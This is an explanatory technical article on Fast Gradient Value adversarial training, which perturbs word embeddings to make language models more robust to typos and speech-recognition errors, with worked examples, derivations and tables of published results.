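# Adversarial training with Fast Gradient Value perturbations for language models that must read noisy text

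## What do typos and speech-recognition errors do to a language model?

Fast Gradient Value (FGV) training adapts a language model to a task so that small changes to its input affect its answers less. Most people who try it want the model to handle noisy text, which contains mistakes a human reader would hardly notice, such as typos or words that speech-recognition software transcribes wrongly. The method works on numbers inside the model rather than the text itself, so whether it can help depends on how a misspelled or wrongly transcribed word changes those numbers.

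### From a request to a loss

Suppose someone types "book a table in Boston" into a restaurant assistant. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, so this request probably becomes five tokens. The model replaces each token with its word embedding, a stored vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The rest of the model receives only these vectors, not the spelling. Training usually places the vector for "Boston" close to those of other cities.

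Layers of arithmetic then mix the five vectors, so that the one in the "Boston" position includes information from "table" and "in", and the last layer turns the result into probabilities, which in a chat model are for the next token. A booking assistant often does slot filling instead, marking the words that give needed details, such as a date or a city. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) gives the example "Play a song by Bob Dylan". "Bob" and "Dylan" get the label "artist", the other four words get an O, for "outside any slot", and the whole sentence gets the intent PlayMusic. In the restaurant request, "Boston" should get "city" and the other words an O.

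The loss measures how wrong a model's probabilities are during training. It is a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and is usually calculated as minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the correct word is "city", a model that gives it a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of about 1.6. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) moved slightly, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

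The same calculation can continue one stage further back, to the embeddings, to produce the input gradient. For each number in the vector for "Boston", this gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed. FGV training starts from the input gradient, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely needs.

Researchers usually score slot filling with the F1 score. If a test contains ten slots and the model marks eight, six of them correctly, its precision (the share of its marks that are right) is 75% and its recall (the share of the true slots that it found) is 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 66.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. A slot normally counts only if the model marks all of it, so a model that marks only "Dylan" in "Bob Dylan" gets no credit for that slot.

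### When the word is wrong

Now the user types "Bostpn". The vocabulary almost certainly has no such entry, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "Bo", "st" and "pn". *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) gives a real case in which a misspelled "what" reaches the model as "wa" and "t". For "Bostpn", the model gets two or three vectors that have little to do with cities instead of one vector near the other cities. It can still get the label right, but only by relying on the words "table in".

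Speech-recognition errors differ from typos because the software outputs words from its own vocabulary. It might transcribe "Boston" as "Austin" or "bossed in". These are ordinary words with well-trained embeddings, and the tokenizer handles them normally, but they change the meaning of the sentence. "Bossed in" leaves no city for the model to find. "Austin" is in a way worse, because the model can label it "city" with full confidence, be scored as correct on the slot label, and still book a table in the wrong city.

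There is decent evidence that the splitting itself does harm. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten in the questions of four reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.5% correctly from correct text, 70.6% when letters were replaced with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and 56.9% when adjacent letters were swapped. Accuracy was still 84.0% with added fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without splitting words. Across 4,160 questions that models had answered correctly from correct text, the degree of splitting was the best predictor of which answers would become wrong.

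In a smaller test, with 100 questions from each of two datasets, Zhu and colleagues substituted sound-alike words to imitate a speech recogniser's errors. The substitutions didn't split any words into smaller pieces, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 93% on GSM8K, compared with 95% on the correct text. With swapped letters, it scored 79%. Errors like those software makes when scanning a printed page split words even more than typos did, yet accuracy hardly fell. Zhu and colleagues think the resulting pieces had appeared in the models' training data. Whether the pieces are familiar therefore seems to matter more than how many there are.

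Another experiment is directly relevant to FGV because it modified the embeddings. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80% on clean GSM8K problems and 42% on mistyped versions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced about three embeddings per mistyped problem with the nearest matches from the correct text, accuracy rose to 52%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. This suggests that the changed embeddings cause part of the loss and that repairing a few of them does not fully reverse it.

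Japanese typists enter sounds that software converts into characters, often producing the wrong word with the same pronunciation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports results for both these errors and typos on JMMLU, a general-knowledge test. The open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 88.3% on correct text, 81.2% with swapped characters, 79.7% with replaced characters and 89.1% with same-sounding wrong words.

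Speech-recognition errors can do harm because a reader can't always work out the intended word from the one transcribed. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, mixed in background noise, and gave the transcripts to language models along with a text that contained the answer. In one case, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". The transcript is good Korean and contains no sign that a word is wrong.

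### Accidents and attacks

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers four kinds of typing error. "Boston" could become "Bostpn" (a neighbouring key replaces the right one), "Bostoin" (an extra key), "Bostn" (a missing letter) or "Bosotn" (two letters swapped, typically ones that different hands type). The standard measure of speech-recognition errors is the word error rate, which counts the words that the software inserted, left out or substituted (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025, *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*).

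Researchers often use "noise" to cover more than typos and speech-recognition errors. The seven types that Sengupta and colleagues collected from dialogue-system traffic include synonyms, paraphrases and text in capitals, and only one of the seven is misspelling. A method that improves average performance across all seven may not help with typos.

The distinction between accidental errors, like those described so far, and edits an attacker chooses to fool the model matters more for FGV. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) describe earlier work in which researchers with full access to a classifier changed the letters that hurt its performance most. Their own edits range from human errors, taken from Wikipedia's edit history, to letters swapped for look-alike symbols, a trick for evading filters. They altered a fifth of the words in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.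 Relative to its normal score, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored about 15 to 20% lower with the human errors and more than 40% lower with the look-alikes.

People mistype words without knowing which letters the model depends on, so users mostly experience its average performance. Tests with deliberately chosen edits come closer to measuring the worst case, and improving the worst case may not improve the average. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier robustness work for mostly using adversarial or synthetic edits. They also found that models handle their keyboard-based typos better than random letter changes, possibly because pretraining text contains many human typos. An FGV perturbation is also a chosen edit, since the gradient determines a harmful direction, so good results against attacks are weak evidence that FGV training helps with accidental errors.

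### How large the problem is now

Typos still reduce the accuracy of large models, though published losses range from under one point to about fifteen. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 9.3. Zhu and colleagues altered only one word in ten, yet GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points, or 14.7 with its reasoning turned up. They used only 100 questions per test for that model, so these figures are rough. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) altered up to a tenth of the words in French questions, and six open models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points.

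| Study | Errors | Model | Correct text | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 word in 10, neighbouring key | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 word in 10, neighbouring key | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, each word with probability 0.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, each word with probability 0.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 |
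| Yu and colleagues | Up to 1 word in 10, three kinds of French error | Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Jung and Choi | Speech transcript, 11% of characters wrong | EXAONE-3.5-32B | 87.0 (F1) | 80.8 (F1) |

Part of the gap between the French figures and the others comes from the design of the tests. Yu and colleagues averaged the results for keyboard typos with those for missing apostrophes and missing accents, which did less harm. They also left all numerals unchanged, as did Zhao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues allowed changes to numerals, and in their mathematics problems a swap that hit a numeral turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, against 33% for other swaps. Booking requests also contain many numbers, such as times, dates and party sizes, so tests that leave numerals unchanged may understate the damage there.

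Larger models seem to handle errors somewhat better. In both model families that Yu and colleagues tested, the larger models lost less accuracy at the higher error rate. Whether reasoning helps is less clear. GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, while Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Newer models may well do better.

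For speech, how much a model's performance drops depends mostly on how bad the transcript is. Jung and Choi scored models by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. Their best model scored 87.0 on the true text and 86.3 on transcripts of clean speech, in which about 3% of characters were wrong. Its score fell to 80.8 when 11% of characters were wrong and to 58.6 when 50% were. All four models, weak and strong, kept about the same share of their starting score at each noise level, which suggests that the transcripts had already lost information the models needed. A warning in the prompt that the question might contain recognition errors did not help.

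In 2021 Sengupta and colleagues tested slot filling on two standard sets of requests, misspelling 15% of the words with errors that people had really made. The F1 score of BERT, then a leading model, fell from 95.6 to 86.5 on ATIS, a set of airline queries, and from 96.3 to 91.2 on Snips, a set of commands to a voice assistant. BERT still recognised the intent almost every time, with accuracy down by at most 1.5 points, probably because several words hint at the intent, while a slot value such as a city may appear only once. Fine-tuning on copies of the requests with artificial misspellings, a form of data augmentation, brought the ATIS F1 score back to 94.6, which makes it a strong baseline for other methods.

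In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the version of ChatGPT then available on slot filling. Its F1 was 71.4 on clean requests, 60.0 with speech errors and 40.7 with typos. Each score is based on about 30 requests, and the "typos" came from non-standard abbreviations, so the size of the drop is not very reliable.

Adversarial training tries to prepare a model for altered input by training it on inputs changed to raise its loss. These changes can be to letters or words in the text, or they can be small shifts of the embeddings in a direction computed from the input gradient. FGV training shifts the embeddings, in the hope that a model that learns to answer correctly from a shifted embedding of "Boston" will also answer correctly from "Bostpn".

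## How is the Fast Gradient Value perturbation calculated?

Shifting an embedding in most directions hardly changes the loss. The FGV perturbation is an estimate of the shift, up to a chosen length, that raises the loss most. Given the input gradient, calculating the perturbation takes one division and one multiplication.

### From the worst case to a formula

Placed end to end, the embeddings of a request form one long vector, e. "Book a table in Boston" has five tokens, so in the smaller version of BERT, which uses 768 numbers per token, e has 3,840 numbers. Write L(e) for the loss and v for the perturbation. The length of v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (its Euclidean or L2 norm). The perturbation size, epsilon or ε, is the upper limit on this length. The worst-case problem is then:

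find the v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε for which L(e + v) is largest.

The loss of a large network is too irregular for an exact solution. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with its first-order approximation, which treats the loss near e as an even slope:

L(e + v) ≈ L(e) + g · v

Here g is the input gradient, and g · v is the dot product: multiply each entry of g by the matching entry of v and add up the results. L(e) stays the same whatever v is, so only g · v matters. The dot product also equals ‖g‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 when v points exactly along g. A longer v in that direction always gives a larger product, so the best choice uses the full length ε:

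v = ε g / ‖g‖

Dividing g by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and multiplying that vector by ε gives it the chosen length. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and g is (3, 4). The length of g is √(9 + 16) = 5. With ε = 0.1, v is 0.1 × (3, 4) / 5 = (0.06, 0.08), and the predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

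The prediction is accurate only for small steps, because the slope of the loss changes along the way. For example, a model might choose between two labels and give the correct one a probability of 90%. If a perturbation lowers the correct label's score by 0.1 relative to the other, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0100 and the true rise is 0.0105. If it lowers the score by 1, the predicted rise is 0.10 and the true rise is 0.16.

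The FGV step can point in the worst direction even when the gradient predicts the change in loss inaccurately. In logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the direction that lowers it fastest is the same everywhere, and the FGV step is the worst one of its length. In a deep network, the FGV step may not be the worst one because the worst direction can change partway through the step, which is why researchers use multi-step perturbations.

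### Sign steps and raw gradients

The answer depends on what ε limits. Suppose it limits the largest change to any single entry instead of the overall length. Each entry can then move by up to ε without using up the allowance of the others, so every entry should move by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

v = ε sign(g)

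Lyu and colleagues derived both rules from one general formula. They also covered a limit on the sum of all the changes, where the entry with the largest gradient gets the whole allowance. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the same solution for a general limit. It also covers ties, where any split of the allowance among the entries that share the largest gradient is equally good.

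With g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, FGSM gives (0.1, 0.1) and a predicted rise of 0.7. This is more than FGV's 0.5 because the FGSM step is about 41% longer. Shortened to length 0.1, the FGSM step becomes (0.071, 0.071) and the predicted rise is about 0.495, slightly less than FGV's. For the 3,840 numbers of the restaurant request, an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 would be about 62 times as long as an FGV step with the same ε, so a value of ε that suits one method won't suit the other.

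The two methods nearly tie here because 3 and 4 are close. If g were (5, 0.1), the predicted rise would be 0.50 with FGV but only 0.36 with a sign step of equal length, because half of the sign step's squared length would go to the second entry, which has little effect on the loss. The choice of method therefore matters more in a language model when the gradient is spread less evenly over the embeddings.

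A third option is to skip the division and add the gradient itself, perhaps multiplied by a fixed number. The perturbation has the same direction as in scaled FGV, but its length varies from example to example. The table compares the rules for g = (3, 4) and for a gradient one tenth as large.

| Rule | Step for g = (3, 4) | Predicted rise | Step for g = (0.3, 0.4) | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
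| FGV scaled to length 0.1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.05 |
| Sign step of length 0.1 | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.495 | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.0495 |
| FGSM with ε = 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.07 |
| Raw gradient × 0.02 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | (0.006, 0.008) | 0.005 |

With the smaller gradient, the raw step is ten times shorter and its predicted effect a hundred times smaller. Such differences are common in training because gradients shrink as a model becomes confident. With two labels, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, so, other things being equal, it is eight times smaller when that probability is 90% than when it is 20%. Training with raw gradients would therefore have nearly all its effect on examples the model still gets wrong. The scaled version moves every example the same distance, however easy the example is, and fails only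 if the gradient is exactly zero.

### The name comes from work on images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the direction that increases the error, add up to a large change in the output. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by FGSM, but only 17.9% after they trained it on a mixture of normal and altered digits. Training with the scaled gradient instead of its sign improved the network much less, which they thought might be because the resulting images were easier to classify.

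Rozsa, Rudd and Boult introduced the name "fast gradient value" two years later, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016). They wanted a greater variety of altered images and defined FGV as the raw gradient, without dividing it by its length. They reasoned that pixels with larger gradients should change more. FGSM altered almost the whole picture, including the background, while FGV concentrated its changes in fewer places.

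The missing division made little difference in practice because they used only the gradient's direction. For each image, they searched along that direction for the shortest step that made the network misclassify it. Networks fine-tuned on the FGV images misclassified 0.70% of ordinary digits and 29.6% of a mixed set of altered digits. The error rates were 0.79% and 31.1% with FGSM images, and 0.94% and 64.2% with neither.

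This does not fit well with the earlier finding that the scaled gradient helped much less than the sign, but the training differed. Goodfellow and colleagues recalculated the perturbations throughout training, while Rozsa and colleagues prepared a fixed set of images beforehand. Neither experiment settles which rule is better for text.

Surveys of the image work kept the original definition. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines FGV as the raw gradient and notes that it doesn't limit the change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as the variant of FGSM that uses the actual gradient. Lyu and colleagues called training with the scaled formula "standard gradient regularization", and according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another group called the formula the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

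### From pixels to word embeddings

Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore added the perturbation to the word embeddings, using the scaled formula. Their formula has a minus sign because they took the gradient of the log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The perturbed embeddings do not correspond to real words, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce them. For this reason, Miyato et al. presented the method only as a way to make a classifier's output more stable, not as a defence against attacks.

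They calculated one gradient length for the whole text, so the tokens share a perturbation of total length ε. Suppose that in "book a table in Boston" the five tokens' parts of the gradient have lengths 1, 0, 2, 2 and 4. The length of the whole gradient is √(1 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. With ε = 0.1, "Boston" moves by 0.08, "table" and "in" by 0.04 each, "book" by 0.02, and "a" not at all. The words that matter most to the answer move furthest. Because the total length is fixed, the same ε disturbs each word less in a long text than in a short one. If the perturbation were spread evenly, each token would move by 0.45ε in a five-token text, but by only 0.06ε in a 239-word film review, the average length in one of their datasets.

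Because the perturbation has a fixed length, training could weaken its effect by making the embeddings larger, without making the model any more stable. For example, if training doubled every embedding and halved the weights applied to them, the model's answers would stay the same, but the perturbation would have half its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the embeddings so that each dimension has a mean of zero and a variance of one across the training text.

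An ε of 5 worked very well for the film reviews. Each word embedding had 256 numbers, so the vector for an average review has a length (norm) of roughly 250. The perturbation is about 2% of that length, even though ε is much larger than the 0.1 used in the examples above.

They also replaced the gradient-based perturbations with random ones, and every gradient-based version did better on the reviews. This is because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a small step in that direction usually changes the loss very little. For a request with 3,840 numbers and a gradient of length 5, a random step of length 0.1 would typically change the loss by about 0.008, up or down, while the FGV step is predicted to raise it by 0.5.

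### What the dialogue papers call it

Vedula, Lipka and colleagues (2019) then used the scaled formula in *Towards Open Intent Discovery for Conversational Text* to train a model for dialogue systems. The model picks out what users want done, such as "make" and "appointment" in a request for a haircut. They also rescaled the embeddings. The later version, *Open Intent Extraction from Natural Language Interactions* (2020), also discards a perturbed example if its embeddings point in too different a direction from the originals.

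In *Adversarial Semantic Decoupling for Recognizing Open-Vocabulary Slots*, Yan, He and colleagues (2020) dealt with slots that can hold almost any words, such as playlist names. They calculated the perturbation for the whole request but added it only to the words in those slots, to push the model towards using the rest of the sentence. After this masking, the step is usually shorter than ε. In *Contrastive Zero-Shot Learning for Cross-Domain Slot Filling with Adversarial Attack*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to slot filling in subject areas for which the model had no training examples. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023) and *Noise-BERT* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) use FGV for noisy requests. Noise-BERT is a slot-filling system that combines FGV with several other kinds of training.

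| Work | Name for the step | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Vedula and colleagues (2020) | Fast gradient method | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Yan and colleagues | Fast Gradient Value | Rozsa and colleagues |
| He and colleagues | Fast Gradient Value | Miyato and colleagues; Vedula and colleagues |
| *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* | Fast Gradient Value | Rozsa and colleagues |
| *Noise-BERT* | Fast Gradient Value | Miyato and colleagues; Vedula and colleagues |

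So the name "Fast Gradient Value" is now used for a formula that the name's inventors did not write down, and two of the papers credit it to work that describes the formula under a different name. The four works in the table that use the name also share an author, Weiran Xu of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, so the usage may be largely one group's habit. A search for evidence on the method would need to include "Fast Gradient Method" as well.

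*Noise-BERT* closely follows the wording of He and colleagues, but it describes e as the direction in which the loss rises. This is probably a mistake, because e stands for the word embeddings in the matching formula of Yan and colleagues, and the rest makes sense if e has that meaning here too.

The papers give little guidance on how large ε should be. Yan and colleagues did best with 1.5, which gave an F1 score of 86.1 on the open-ended slots of the Snips voice commands, compared with 84.4 for 1.0 and 82.1 for 3.0. He and colleagues, also using Snips, did best with 0.1, the smallest of the seven values they plotted, so an even smaller one might have done better. The two models and tasks differed, and the effect of a given ε depends on the size of the embeddings. *Noise-BERT* says only that ε is small, so its training is hard to reproduce exactly.

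### A version that needs no labels

The FGV perturbation is calculated from the loss, which requires the correct answer. Virtual adversarial training does not need the correct answer because it compares the model's output probabilities with and without a perturbation. It looks for the perturbation of length ε that changes these probabilities most, then trains the model to keep them nearly the same when that perturbation is added. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

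The straight-line approximation fails here because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so its gradient there is also zero. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) instead uses how sharply the divergence curves upwards. The computer first adds a tiny random vector to the input, then calculates the gradient of the divergence there and scales that gradient to length ε.

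A small example shows why this works. Suppose the divergence for a perturbation (a, b) is half of 4a² + b², which curves four times as sharply along the first number as along the second. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 is (0.1, 0). Starting from the random vector (0.01, 0.01), the gradient is (0.04, 0.01), which scales to about (0.097, 0.024). This produces 96% of the largest possible divergence for that length. Repeating the calculation from the new direction would bring the result closer to the worst perturbation, but one round was enough for good results on the benchmarks in the 2017 paper.

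The method needs no labels, so it can also learn from raw text. Miyato and colleagues had 25,000 labelled film reviews for training and could add 50,000 unlabelled ones. The dialogue papers in the table all used labelled requests and the ordinary version.

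## What happens in a training step with a second forward pass?

Every update to the model's weights changes which small shift of the embeddings would increase its loss most, so FGV training recalculates the perturbation for each batch. It then runs the model again on the shifted embeddings and uses the second loss in the update, but is otherwise the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

### The step in order

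A forward pass runs the model from the embeddings to the loss. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse to find the gradients. The version below adds the losses from the two forward passes, as Miyato and colleagues did for film reviews and Zhao and colleagues did in *Noise-BERT*.

```
for each batch of texts x with labels y:
    e     = embeddings(x)
    loss1 = loss(model(e), y)             # clean forward pass
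    g     = gradient of loss1 in e        # backward pass
    v     = constant(epsilon * g / length(g))
    loss2 = loss(model(e + v), y)         # second forward pass
    total = loss1 + loss2
    change the weights to lower total     # backward pass, update
```

The label stays the same in both passes, on the assumption that such a small shift doesn't change the right answer.

The vector v depends on the gradient, which depends on the weights. Miyato and colleagues calculated v from a frozen copy of the current weights, so the update treats it as a constant. Otherwise the computer would also have to work out how changing the weights would alter v, which requires second derivatives and takes extra time and memory.

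### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (1, 0.25), and a classifier multiplies them by the weights (1.2, −1.6) and adds the results to get a score. The correct label is 1 and ε is 0.2.

1. **Clean pass.** The score is 1.2 × 1 − 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.8. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.690 for label 1, so the loss is 0.371.
2. **Backward pass.** For this classifier, the input gradient is −(1 − 0.690) times the weights, or (−0.372, 0.496). Its length is 0.620.
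3. **Perturbation.** Scaling the gradient to length 0.2 gives (−0.12, 0.16).
4. **Second forward pass.** The shifted embedding is (0.88, 0.41). The score falls to 0.4, the probability to 0.599, and the loss rises to 0.513. The first-order prediction was 0.371 + 0.2 × 0.620 = 0.495, which is too low because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.
5. **Update.** The gradient of each loss in the weights is −(1 − probability) times the embedding used. This gives (−0.310, −0.078) for the clean pass and (−0.353, −0.165) for the second, which add up to (−0.663, −0.242). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (1.266, −1.576).

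With the new weights, the loss is 0.349 on the clean embedding and 0.486 on the shifted one. The second pass also changed the direction of the update. The clean loss alone would have moved the second weight a quarter as far as the first, while the perturbed loss moves it almost half as far. The second weight lowers the correct label's score here, and the perturbation enlarged the input it multiplies, so the update corrects that weight more.

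One step makes this classifier slightly more sensitive. The length of its weight vector determines how far a shift of length 0.2 can move the score, and the step increased the vector's length from 2 to 2.02. Both losses still fell because the score for the correct label rose.

### Combining the two losses

For a small perturbation, the perturbed loss is roughly L + ε‖g‖, where L is the clean loss. The sum of the clean and perturbed losses is then about 2L + ε‖g‖, and their average is about L + ½ε‖g‖. Giving the perturbed loss a smaller share therefore has much the same effect as choosing a smaller ε. In the worked example, the average is 0.442, and the perturbed loss with ε halved to 0.1 is 0.437.

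Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, gave the clean and perturbed losses a weight of 0.5 each when training classifiers for Bengali hate speech, and perturbed the embeddings only in every other epoch (one pass through the training data). Pan, Hang and colleagues, in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, also weighted the two losses equally. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal vectors for the clean and perturbed versions of a text together and pushes those for different texts apart. *Noise-BERT* gives its contrastive loss a weight of 0.3 and the sum of the clean and perturbed losses a weight of 0.7.

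*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) adds 0.5 times the perturbed loss to the clean loss and describes this as equal weighting. This actually gives the clean loss twice the weight of the perturbed loss, so to a first approximation it acts like training on the perturbed loss alone with a third of the stated ε.

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained normally for three epochs, then updated the weights using only the perturbed loss. If the perturbed loss is not higher than the clean loss, their program divides ε by ten and tries again, up to a set number of times.

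The ratio of the two losses matters more than whether they are added or averaged. With plain gradient descent, adding them nearly doubles the size of the update. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the doubling largely cancels out. The doubling can still matter if the program caps the length of the gradient before the update, as Miyato and colleagues' program did.

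### Which vectors to move

A model stores the embedding of each token in its vocabulary as a row of a matrix, and copies the rows it needs for each text. Miyato and colleagues added the perturbation to these copies, as did Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) in *FreeLB*, a method that takes several gradient steps. The embedding of "Boston" can therefore move in different directions in different requests. Models such as BERT also add vectors that encode each token's position, which FreeLB does not perturb.

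Pan and colleagues perturbed the matrix itself. Every occurrence of "Boston" in the batch then moves the same way, in a direction based on the sum of their gradients. Tokens that aren't in the batch have no gradient and don't move. On seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, perturbing the matrix gave an average score of 85.2 with BERT-large, compared with 84.6 for perturbing the copies. With RoBERTa-large the scores were 89.4 and 89.0. Pan and colleagues used sign steps. They reported no spread across repeated runs for this comparison, so the evidence for a difference this small is weak.

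When FGV perturbs the embedding matrix, it divides the gradient by the norm of the whole matrix gradient, so ε limits the combined perturbation for all the texts in the batch. If 32 texts contribute equally to the gradient and have few tokens in common, each text's embeddings move by about ε/√32, or 0.18ε.

Even when each text has its own perturbation, ε can limit the perturbation's length for the whole text or for each token. Miyato and colleagues limit it for the whole text, as does FreeLB. In the earlier example of "book a table in Boston", where the tokens' gradients had lengths 1, 0, 2, 2 and 4, a limit of 0.1 for the whole request gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.5. With a limit of 0.1 for each token, every token except "a" moves by 0.1 and the predicted rise is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 0.9. Limiting each token makes the total perturbation longer and puts a larger share of it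 on words that hardly affect the answer.

Perturbing deeper layers seems to work badly. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that the model must sort into 77 categories. Accuracy was 57.6% when they perturbed the embeddings and 6 to 7% when they perturbed the output of layer 1, 5 or 10. They argued that no real sentence could produce the resulting internal vectors. However, ordinary training on the same number of examples reached 66.4% elsewhere in their results, so these runs must have differed in some other way, and the comparison may be weak evidence about the best settings for deeper layers.

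### Dropout

Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. If dropout removes different numbers in the two passes, the gradient comes from one version of the network and the perturbation goes into another. For example, an embedding entry that dropout removed in the first pass has a gradient of zero, so the perturbation doesn't change it even if the second pass uses it.

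Miyato and colleagues applied dropout to the embeddings before calculating the perturbation, which worked best for them. In the FreeLB experiments, Zhu and colleagues set the same numbers to zero in every pass. They compared this with fresh dropout in each pass, using RoBERTa-large on three GLUE tasks and taking the median of five runs. Keeping the same dropout scored 88.1 against 87.1 on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), 71.1 against 69.3 on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), and 91.4 against 90.9 on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same). Repeated runs varied by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points, so only the CoLA difference is clearly larger than that variation. FreeLB took three gradient steps here, and changing the dropout between passes may do less harm with only one.

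### Stopping the embeddings from growing

Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings so that training could not weaken the perturbation by enlarging them. Without normalization, doubling the embedding in the worked example to (2, 0.5) and halving the weights to (0.6, −0.8) leaves the score at 0.8 and the clean loss at 0.371. The perturbation is still (−0.12, 0.16), but it now lowers the score by only 0.2. The second loss is therefore 0.437 instead of 0.513, and the total loss falls. With normalization, doubling all the embeddings also doubles the standard deviation that divides them, so the doubling does not lower the loss.

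Normalizing the embeddings of an already trained model would disturb the layers above, which learned to work with the original values. *Scale-invariant-Fine-Tuning (SiFT) for Improved Generalization in Classification* (Wang, Kuang and Bharti, 2021), a student project based on a brief description by DeBERTa's developers, avoids this by reversing the normalization after adding the perturbation. For each token, the program subtracts the mean of the embedding's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, adds the perturbation v, then multiplies by σ and adds the mean back. The result is e + σv, where e is the original embedding. The step therefore grows with the embedding, and unperturbed embeddings reach the layers above unchanged.

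FreeLB does not normalize the embeddings. Fine-tuning is usually short and uses a low learning rate, so the embeddings probably don't grow much. Methods such as LoRA train small added matrices and normally leave the embeddings fixed, so the embeddings don't grow at all.

### Choosing epsilon

Published values of ε range from 0.0001 to 5, but they limit different quantities, such as the change to each entry or to the whole text. In a model with 768 numbers per token, a sign step of 0.0001 per entry has a length of 0.0001 × √768, or about 0.0028, per token, and a step of 0.1 has a length of about 2.8. Where ε limits the change to the whole text, the table assumes that the change is spread evenly over the tokens.

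| Work | Step | ε | What ε limits | Length per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | FGV | 5 | Whole text, normalized embeddings | 0.32 (239 words) | Clean + perturbed |
| *Noise-BERT*, Zhao and colleagues | FGV | "Small" | Not stated | Unknown | 0.7 × (clean + perturbed) + 0.3 × contrastive |
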